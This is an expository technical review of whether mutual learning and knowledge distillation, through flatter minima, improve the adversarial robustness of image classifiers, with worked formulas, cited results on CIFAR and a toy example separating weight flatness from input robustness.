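# Mutual learning and knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness, and whether clean accuracy carries over to robust accuracy

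## Adversarial robustness, distillation and the argument that connects them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its input in order to cause a mistake. Knowledge distillation, which became popular as a way to compress large models, trains one neural network to reproduce the output probabilities of another. In mutual learning, a variant of distillation, several networks train at the same time and imitate one another. Mutual learning raises accuracy on ordinary images, and *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) attributed the gain to "more robust" solutions. "Robust" has two meanings here, and whether these solutions should also be harder to attack depends on which one is meant.

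### Adversarial examples and the measurement of robustness

An image classifier computes a score for each class (a logit) and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed by a small perturbation, chosen to make the model err. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal version. Let $g$ be a classifier with scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ if

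$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The most common choice of $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32 colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the usual budget is 8/255, the value that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed for their public leaderboard of defended models. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR picture by up to eight steps, in whichever direction does the most damage. The budget is small so that the true label of the picture should stay the same.

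*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), points out that random noise has to be very strong before it changes a typical network's answer. Yet for virtually any image and any network, the decision boundary (the border between the regions of two classes) lies very close in some direction. Adversarial perturbations are chosen to point in those rare directions.

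Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the worst perturbation is at least as bad as none. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, here called the survival share, is the fraction of correctly classified inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

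Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers run attacks instead, and an attack is only a search. When it succeeds, it proves that the model fails on that image; when it fails, a better search might still have succeeded. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack. Three attacks recur throughout this literature:

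- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence (two PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and one that needs no gradients), each on the images that withstood the previous ones.

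The survival share can depend heavily on the choice of attack. In *Mutual Adversarial Training*, Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, after standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 84.21%. Its robust accuracy was 63.95% under FGSM, a survival share of 0.76, and 49.52% under PGD with 100 steps, a share of 0.59. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by only about a tenth of a point, but that is weak evidence that a stronger attack would do no better, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to get stuck after a few iterations. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps. They ran AutoAttack and a version that needs slightly more computation on more than 50 published models, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one.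 For 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

Part of the overestimation comes from gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because attacks get no useful gradient, even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein describe how this can happen unintentionally. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference to zero, the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the model's predictions. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective; dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Distillation directly affects how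 confident a network's outputs are, so gradient masking is a risk for all the results that follow. Liu and colleagues check for two signs of it: a one-step attack that does better than a many-step attack, and an attack computed on another network that does better than one computed on the target itself.

### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still describe adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence. It means training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

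$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $(x, y)$ for an image and its label drawn at random from the data, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over such draws, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than the budget $\epsilon$. The term in brackets is the robust loss, which is the loss on adversarial examples instead of clean inputs. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the images that the attack produced. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, often for ten steps, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. The update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the next batch needs new ones.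 If $\epsilon$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

The method has improved since Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest PGD attacks. In a recent count of the RobustBench entries, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy, so its survival share is about 0.80. The best ordinary model in the same comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy.

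Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) report a CIFAR-10 model whose robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Such a decline is rare in ordinary training, where test loss generally keeps falling along with training loss. Rice and colleagues found that keeping the best earlier checkpoint matched the gains of virtually all the newer training algorithms of the time. This complicates any claim that distillation makes a student more robust, because a method can beat a fully trained baseline merely by preventing the late decline.

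### Distillation and mutual learning

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, add a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Suppose a network assigns the logits 5, 2 and 0 to the classes "car", "truck" and "carrot". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%; at $T = 4$ they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The order is the same, but the small probabilities are now large enough to influence training.

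The reason for distilling is the small probabilities that a teacher network gives to incorrect classes. The usual training target is one-hot, which puts all the probability on the correct class and treats every other class as equally wrong. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Hinton and colleagues observe that a network may give an image of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that this chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and that such ratios carry information about how the network generalises. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) suggests that several high probabilities for one image may mean that the image lies near a decision boundary between those classes.

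In knowledge distillation, then, a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The mismatch is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

with $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows very large when the student gives almost no probability to a class that the teacher considers possible. A typical student minimises a weighted sum of two terms,

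$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\, T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with the true label, the superscripts give the temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the soft-label term, which shrink as $1/T^2$. (Hinton and colleagues use the cross-entropy with the soft labels in place of the KL divergence. The two differ by an amount that does not depend on the student, so they give the same gradients.) In an early test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67.

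Mutual learning is distillation among networks trained at the same time, each serving as both teacher and student. Every network starts untrained and minimises its ordinary loss plus a KL term that pulls its predicted probabilities towards those of its peers.

The methods described so far do not involve an attacker, although *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed distillation on clean images as a defence. In adversarial distillation, the student matches the teacher's soft labels on adversarially perturbed inputs, which makes the KL term part of the min-max problem. The teacher can be robust, meaning that it was itself adversarially trained, or clean-trained, meaning that it saw only unmodified inputs.

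### Two meanings of "robust"

When Zhang and colleagues write of "more robust (flatter) minima", the robust object is a setting of the weights. Training stops at some $\theta$ where the training loss is low. If the loss changes little when the weights are perturbed, $\theta$ is a flat minimum; if the loss climbs steeply, the minimum is sharp. When Mądry and colleagues write of robust models, they mean classifiers whose answers survive changes to the input. Set side by side, the two properties concern

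$$L(\theta + \nu,\, x,\, y) \quad \text{and} \quad L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y),$$

with a change $\nu$ to the weights on the left and a change $\delta$ to the image on the right. The spaces in which these changes live have little in common. Zhang and colleagues count half a million weights in a small ResNet-32 and 36.5 million in the much larger WRN-28-10, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 values whichever network reads it. The usual tests differ too. To probe flatness, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the weights and look at the loss over the training set, and one measure in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) likewise rates a minimum as flatter the more weight noise it tolerates. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the worst $\delta$ for each image separately.

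The term "flatness" is also ambiguous, because it is ordinarily used for both the clean loss and the robust loss. These are different functions of the same weights, so a network can sit in a flat region of one and a steep region of the other. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) plots the robust loss around the trained weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues perturbed networks trained without adversarial examples and measured the clean loss.

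### The argument

The case for expecting protection from mutual learning has three premises.

The first premise is that learning from peers leads to flatter minima. Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that all the networks in a group soon predict the correct class of each training image, but rank different classes second and third because they started from different weights. Matching these lower-ranked predictions makes each network spread its probability over more classes, which raises the entropy of its output. Earlier work had linked high-entropy outputs to flat minima.

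The second premise is that flatter minima give better clean accuracy. This idea is much older than mutual learning; *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) traces the explicit search for flat minima to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1994. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the loss on the training data, and that a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Strictly, the premise concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new data and the loss on the training set. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the networks fitted the training set perfectly with or without peers, so a smaller gap was nearly equivalent to a higher test accuracy.

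Premise 3: better clean accuracy brings better robust accuracy. The definitions alone lend this some plausibility, since

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{survival share}.$$

If clean accuracy rose while the survival share stayed constant, robust accuracy would rise in proportion. For the ResNet-18 that Liu and colleagues tested under 100-step PGD, two more points of clean accuracy would then add roughly 1.2 points of robust accuracy. The premise therefore requires that the survival share start above zero and that whatever raises clean accuracy not lower the share by enough to cancel the gain.

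Some papers skip clean accuracy and link flatness directly to robustness. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* cites earlier observations that flatter models are often more robust, then asks whether this always holds. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020) make a looser link in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, where they train a robust network alongside a clean-trained one and list signs of "convergence to a flatter minima" among the desirable characteristics of the result. The direct link can hold even when premise 3 is false, because a flat minimum might protect against changed inputs in a way unrelated to clean accuracy. It can also fail when all three premises are true, since flatness might help only through clean accuracy and not improve the survival share.

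## Deep mutual learning and the evidence for flatter minima

The original evidence for the first premise is one experiment, the weight-noise test in Zhang and colleagues' *Deep Mutual Learning*. Later papers measured flatness in more detail, but mostly in students of a fixed teacher rather than in networks that teach each other.

### The algorithm

Mutual learning starts with two networks that have different random weights. For an image with label $y$, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two networks predict. Each network has its own loss:

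$$L_1 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad L_2 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_2) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2).$$

The peer's prediction comes first in the KL term, which is the teacher's place. Zhang and colleagues use the ordinary softmax, with no raised temperature, and give the two terms equal weight. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of images (64 at a time for CIFAR-100) and compute both networks' predictions.
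2. Take one gradient step on $L_1$ to update the first network, with $p_2$ as a fixed target.
3. Compute the predictions again, because the first network has changed.
4. Take one gradient step on $L_2$ to update the second network.

With $K$ networks, network $k$ minimises

$$L_k = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_k) + \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{l \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, p_k).$$

The factor $1/(K-1)$ keeps the peers' influence from outweighing the true labels as the group grows. After training, any one of the networks can make predictions alone, so the method adds computation only during training.

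A small example shows what the KL terms do. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the networks predict $p_1 = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ and $p_2 = (0.80, 0.05, 0.15)$. Both are right, but the second network takes the third class much more seriously. The penalty on the first network is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1) = 0.80 \ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.08} + 0.15 \ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.02} \approx -0.0942 - 0.0235 + 0.3022,$$

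or about 0.185. The penalty on the second network, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$, is $0.1060 + 0.0376 - 0.0403$, or about 0.103. The third class accounts for the difference: it adds 0.302 to the first network's penalty and takes 0.040 off the second's. Nearly ruling out a class that the peer considers possible is expensive, while the opposite mistake costs little.

The gradient of the first network's total loss is twice the gradient of the cross-entropy with a soft label, the average of the one-hot label and the peer's prediction, which here is $(0.90, 0.025, 0.075)$. The first network already assigns the correct class a probability of 0.90, so a gradient step does not change that logit, but it lowers the second and raises the third. At this point in training, the peer affects only how the network ranks the wrong classes.

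### Accuracy on clean images

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in several ways. MobileNet, another compact network, scores 73.65% when trained alone, and the much larger WRN-28-10 scores 78.69%.

| How the ResNet-32 trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 68.99% |
| Distilled from a fixed MobileNet | 69.12% |
| Distilled from a fixed WRN-28-10 | 69.48% |
| Mutually with a WRN-28-10 | 70.73% |
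| Mutually with a MobileNet | 71.10% |
| Mutually with another ResNet-32 | 71.19% and 70.75% |

(For the first network in the last row, the paper prints a gain of 1.20 points over training alone. Its own accuracies give 2.20.)

A peer nearly ten points better than the student was no more useful than a second ResNet-32. Two large networks, both WRN-28-10s, also gained from training together, reaching 80.28% and 80.08%. The difference between mutual learning and a fixed teacher was larger on Market-1501, a collection of street-camera pictures used to test whether a system can find the same person again. Zhang and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is higher when a search ranks pictures of the right person near the top. A MobileNet scored 46.07 alone and 45.16 when it learned from a frozen MobileNet. Two MobileNets that learned from each other scored 52.95 and 51.26. Larger groups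 did better still, and their results varied less.

Other groups found smaller gains. *Be Your Own Teacher* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared mutual learning with ordinary distillation from a fixed teacher, using four teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100. Mutual learning beat training alone by only 0.15 to 0.63 points, and distillation did better than mutual learning in three of the four pairs. In *Generalization Matters* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a ResNet-32 reached 94.27% on CIFAR-10 with mutual learning and 93.26% with labels alone, but on CIFAR-100 the figures were 72.82% and 72.76%. The CIFAR-100 network trained on labels alone was already almost four points better than the one in the original paper, which may have left less room for a peer to improve it. The clean gain seems real, but its size depends heavily on the training recipe.

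### The noise test

Zhang and colleagues asked whether mutual learning had found a wider minimum, since a perfect fit to the training data ruled out a deeper one. They added independent Gaussian noise, at several levels, to every weight of MobileNets trained on Market-1501 with and without peers. The training losses were equal before the noise was added, but afterwards the loss of the independent network jumped, while that of the mutually trained network rose much less.

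This test has a simple mathematical reading. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum, small noise $\nu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the loss on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \nu)\big] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature over all directions in weight space. A smaller rise means a smaller trace. Curvature in the steepest single direction, the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, can still be high, because random noise rarely points that way. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) treats the trace and the spectral norm (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value) as the two typical ways to reduce the Hessian to one number. Both depend on the scale of the weights as well as on the shape of the valley.

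The result is clear evidence for premise 1, but it covers only one architecture on one dataset, and the only control is a network trained without peers. Zhang and colleagues did not run any adversarial attacks, so their test does not measure the networks' robust accuracy.

### High-entropy predictions as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wider minimum to higher-entropy predictions, which the asymmetry in the worked example encourages. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the mean prediction entropy over the training images was 1.7099 with mutual learning and 0.2602 without. In natural logarithms, the first figure corresponds to an even spread over about 5.5 classes and the second to about 1.3. They rely on earlier work for the link between entropy and flatness.

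There is a problem with joining the two findings, because they come from different networks. The noise test used MobileNets on Market-1501, and the entropies belong to a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. A network that gives the correct one of 100 classes a probability $q$ can have an entropy of at most

$$-q \ln q - (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{99}.$$

For a mean entropy of 1.71, the mean of $q$ can therefore be no higher than about 0.75, so the training cross-entropy is at least 0.29. The mutually trained ResNet-32 cannot have been near zero loss. Zhang and colleagues found minima of equal depth on Market-1501, but this may not hold on CIFAR-100. If the depths differ, comparing the widths of the minima is less informative.

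Zhang and colleagues offer a second piece of support for the entropy account. They compared networks that learn from each peer separately with networks that learn from the average prediction $\bar p$ of all their peers. With five MobileNets on Market-1501, learning from the average worked worse, even though an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. The averaged target was also more sharply peaked on the correct class, and they conclude that averaging removes the secondary probabilities that make peers useful.

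Their own formulas do not predict any difference, though. For fixed peers,

$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{l \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, p_k) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p_k) + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on network $k$. The two losses have identical gradients, so separate peers and their averaged prediction should train network $k$ in the same way. Averaging probabilities also cannot make them more peaked than the peers are on average. The reported gap must come from something that the equations leave out. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities would be one candidate, and chance variation between runs another. Either way, the ensemble result is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

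A rival explanation is that any soft labels would have the same effect. Label smoothing, for example, produces them without a teacher by giving the correct class 0.9 and splitting the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that peers choose alternative classes in a more informed way than a blind preference for high entropy does, but their noise test has no label-smoothing control to support this. The frozen MobileNet's failure to help on Market-1501 does not rule out the rival explanation, even though it also supplied soft labels. A network that has finished fitting its training set is likely to be very confident on those images, so its labels may have been almost one-hot, whereas peers that are still learning are less confident. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of having peers from the benefit of having softer targets.

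### Later measurements with a fixed teacher

Self-distillation comes closer to separating the two. One network trains on the labels and is then frozen, and a second network of the same architecture learns from both the labels and the first network's soft labels. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One round of self-distillation lowered both, but further rounds, in which each student became the next teacher, only made them fluctuate. On these datasets, soft labels from a frozen teacher are evidently enough to flatten the minimum without simultaneous peers.

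The pattern broke on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where Pham and colleagues obtained these values for a ResNet-18:

| Network | Test accuracy | Trace | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 197.53 | 9.24 |
| Student, round 1 | 95.94% | 205.79 | 11.20 |
| Student, round 2 | 95.67% | 98.62 | 8.30 |
| Student, round 3 | 95.17% | 271.71 | 12.87 |

On SVHN, the most accurate student was slightly sharper than its teacher, and the flattest student came second in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, self-distilled students had flatter minima than networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that builds flatness into the training objective. But without strong data augmentation, SAM was more accurate, at 96.25% against 95.84% for the best ResNet-18 student. Pham and colleagues nevertheless suggest that self-distillation works because of flatness. Their CIFAR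 results fit that explanation for a single round, but the SVHN and SAM comparisons suggest that it is incomplete.

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *DOT*, studied the more usual case of a large fixed teacher and a small student. They plotted the cross-entropy around the student's weights on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. Distillation gave a visibly flatter landscape on both. It also left the student with a higher cross-entropy on the training set, and longer training did not remove the difference. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between fitting the labels and matching the teacher. Distillation therefore led to a wider but shallower minimum in this case, whereas the minima in the original noise test were equally deep.

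Two other studies found little or no flattening, both with weak teachers. *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (2023) concerns networks trained on a small synthetic dataset that stands in for a large one. When a three-layer network taught a ResNet-18, distillation smoothed the loss only marginally. Most of the smoothing came from DropPath, which randomly skips parts of the network during training. *SPRKD* (2026) compared three students, including one trained from scratch, at detecting malaria in blood smear images. The student trained by ordinary distillation had the largest trace and the largest spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value). It copied its teacher almost perfectly, stalled near 70% accuracy and still had considerable room to lower its loss on the true labels. This remaining loss complicates the comparison, because curvature away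 from a minimum does not measure how wide the minimum is. Still, these results are evidence against assuming that distillation automatically produces flatness.

### Later measurements with simultaneous teachers

There is less evidence on networks that train together. Zhang, Song and colleagues repeated the noise test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and their method also kept training accuracy high at noise levels where the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed. But their method differs a lot from mutual learning, because it attaches extra classifiers at three shallower points of a single network and trains them to imitate the deepest classifier's predictions and internal features. The deepest classifier, which is the one they tested, learns only from the true labels. The extra classifiers may account for most of the method's benefit, since adding them without distillation raised accuracy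 from 77.09% to 78.38%, and distillation added only another 0.26 points. Zhang, Song and colleagues also found that further ordinary training of the deepest classifier improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and they asked whether the flat minimum was ideal.

*Generalization Matters* examines mutual learning itself and reports evidence against the idea that it leads to flatter minima. Zhang, Xue and colleagues projected the weights of several ResNet-32s onto two dimensions and plotted the training loss over the plane, for both CIFAR datasets. Two independently trained networks ended in separate sharp basins, and so did two mutually trained ones. Only their own method, which repeatedly averages the students' weights, led to a broad basin.

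This is a visual comparison in two dimensions out of roughly half a million, by researchers promoting a rival method, so it cannot overturn the noise test. The set-up may also have handicapped mutual learning, because all four networks in each plot started from the same weights. The original method starts its networks from different weights so that they will disagree about the secondary classes. A Hessian trace for each network would have made the comparison much more informative.

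In the same paper, mutual learning was more accurate than SAM in six of ten cases, which covered five architectures on two datasets. If the basins are as sharp as they look in the plots, mutual learning must get much of its accuracy from something other than flatness.

*Right Time to Learn* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest noise test with simultaneous training. Its baseline is one-way online distillation, in which teacher and student train at the same time but only the student imitates. In the proposed variant, the teacher trains ahead for 1.5 passes through the data, then stays fixed while the student catches up on the same batches. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the variant's students withstood weight noise better than the baseline's. The timing of teacher and student training therefore also affects how flat the result is.

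Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume a squared-error loss and a student with output $f$ that fits every label exactly. The trace of the Hessian is then

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2 + \alpha\, e_i\, \mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_\theta^2 f(x_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on distillation and $e_i$ is the gap between the label and the teacher's output for image $i$. A teacher that is further ahead has smaller gaps, and they conclude that the trace must be smaller too. The conclusion does not follow in general. The products in the second term can be positive or negative, so shrinking the gaps can raise the sum as easily as lower it. And for a perfect teacher the second term vanishes, which leaves the curvature that the same weights would have without any distillation. The formula therefore gives no reason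 to expect a distilled network to be flatter than an ordinary one, and the case for the spaced teacher rests on the experiments.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues in the original work, Sun and colleagues also attacked their networks, using the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. Robust accuracy was about 31% without the spaced teacher, which raised it by 0.11 points for ResNet-18, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 1.99 for ResNet-101. Clean accuracy rose by 1.38, 1.92 and 1.19 points. The table of attack results gives no perturbation budget, so these figures are hard to compare with results at 8/255. The share of correct answers that survived the attack rose from 0.44 to 0.46 for ResNet-101. It fell slightly for ResNet-18 (from 0.441 to 0.434) and ResNet-50 (from 0.436 to 0.430), even though those students tolerated noise in their weights better.

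## Whether flatness in the weights protects against changes in the input

The results for the spaced teacher suggest that flatness in the weights may improve clean accuracy without directly protecting against an attacker. Flatter models do tend to have higher clean accuracy, although this depends on how researchers measure flatness. The evidence that flatness directly protects against attacks is stronger when the robust loss is flat than when the clean loss is, and the noise test on mutual learning examined the clean loss.

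### Flatness and clean accuracy

Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection to premise 2 in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They showed that rescaling a network's weights can change its Hessian without changing any of its predictions. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant doesn't change the output.

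Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still differ in flatness. Let $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, with target output 1 at $x = 1$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - 1)^2$. The weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly, and so do $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both pairs compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. But the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

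Rescaling the weights also changes measured flatness considerably in real networks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1990. Scaling the weights up reduced the eigenvalue to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7936, but the network's robustness stayed the same.

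Scale-invariant measures avoid this. One approach limits the perturbation of each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's size, so that larger weights receive proportionally larger perturbations. Another multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, take the second route and define the relative sharpness of a layer with weights $w$ as

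$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian for that layer alone. In the two-weight example, each layer has a relative sharpness of $w_1^2 w_2^2 = 1$ before and after the rescaling.

Even with better measures, the evidence from large comparisons is mixed. Stutz and colleagues cite a large-scale study in which the loss increase under worst-case weight perturbations predicted generalisation well. Walter and colleagues cite later work by Kaur and colleagues (2022) and Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), which found that sharpness often reflects the training hyperparameters more than how well a network generalises. Premise 2 is therefore safest when the compared networks share a training recipe, as a mutually trained network and an otherwise identical network without peers roughly do.

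### Matching input changes with weight changes

The case for the shortcut starts from a single layer that computes $Wx$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the layer's output by $W\delta$. A change $V$ to the weights alters the output by $Vx$. If

$$V = \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2},$$

then $Vx = W\delta$, and all the later layers receive exactly the same numbers in both cases. This weight change is also no larger, in relative terms, than the input change:

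$$\frac{\|V\|}{\|W\|} \le \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

So if the loss on an image stays low under every weight change of up to 6%, it also stays low under every input change of up to 6%. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use a looser version of this reasoning in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* to explain why training for flatness might improve robustness.

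Ordinary flatness, however, is a much weaker property than flatness under every weight change of up to 6% for this image. The matching $V$ points in one direction, and random noise spread over half a million weights typically has only about 1/700 of its length along any given direction, so a test with random noise would barely detect a steep slope there. $V$ also depends on the image, whereas flatness usually concerns the average loss over many images. A weight change that ruins the prediction for one image may barely affect that average.

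The required size is demanding too. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel is about 6.3% of the image's length. When Stutz and colleagues searched for the worst weight changes in adversarially trained networks, they limited them to 0.075% of each layer's size, since the robust loss increased quickly even at 0.5%. They changed all layers at once, which makes the two numbers hard to compare directly. Still, real networks are probably nowhere near flat enough for the matching argument to cover the usual budget. (In a convolutional first layer, which applies the same weights at many positions, an exact match may not even exist.)

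### Two equally flat classifiers

A hypothetical example shows how flatness can fail to distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one. The input $x$ has a first coordinate of 1 and a hundred further coordinates of 0.1, and its correct label is positive. Two linear classifiers predict "positive" if the score $w \cdot x$ is above zero. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and ignores the rest. Classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of the other hundred coordinates and ignores the first.

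| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (margin) on $x$ | 1 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 |
| Length of the weight vector | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the logistic-loss Hessian | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Score after a shift of 0.2 per coordinate | 0.8 | −1 |

The Hessians agree in every entry. For the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ with margin $m$, the Hessian with respect to the weights is

$$\sigma(m)\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\, x x^\top, \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

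which depends only on the margin and the input. In fact the whole landscape is the same, because adding $\nu$ to the weights gives either classifier a margin of $1 + \nu \cdot x$. No noise test could tell them apart, and their relative sharpness is equal as well. Yet an attacker who lowers every coordinate by 0.2 only dents A's margin, while B's answer flips because each of its hundred inputs changes sign.

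The matching argument is still correct here, but it implies different amounts of protection for the two classifiers. The attack lowers A's score by 0.2 and B's by 2, and the smallest weight changes with the same effects have lengths of 0.14 and 1.41. Flatness measures how fast the loss rises for a given weight change, which is equal for A and B. But the same input perturbation amounts to a weight change ten times as large for B, and flatness doesn't measure that difference.

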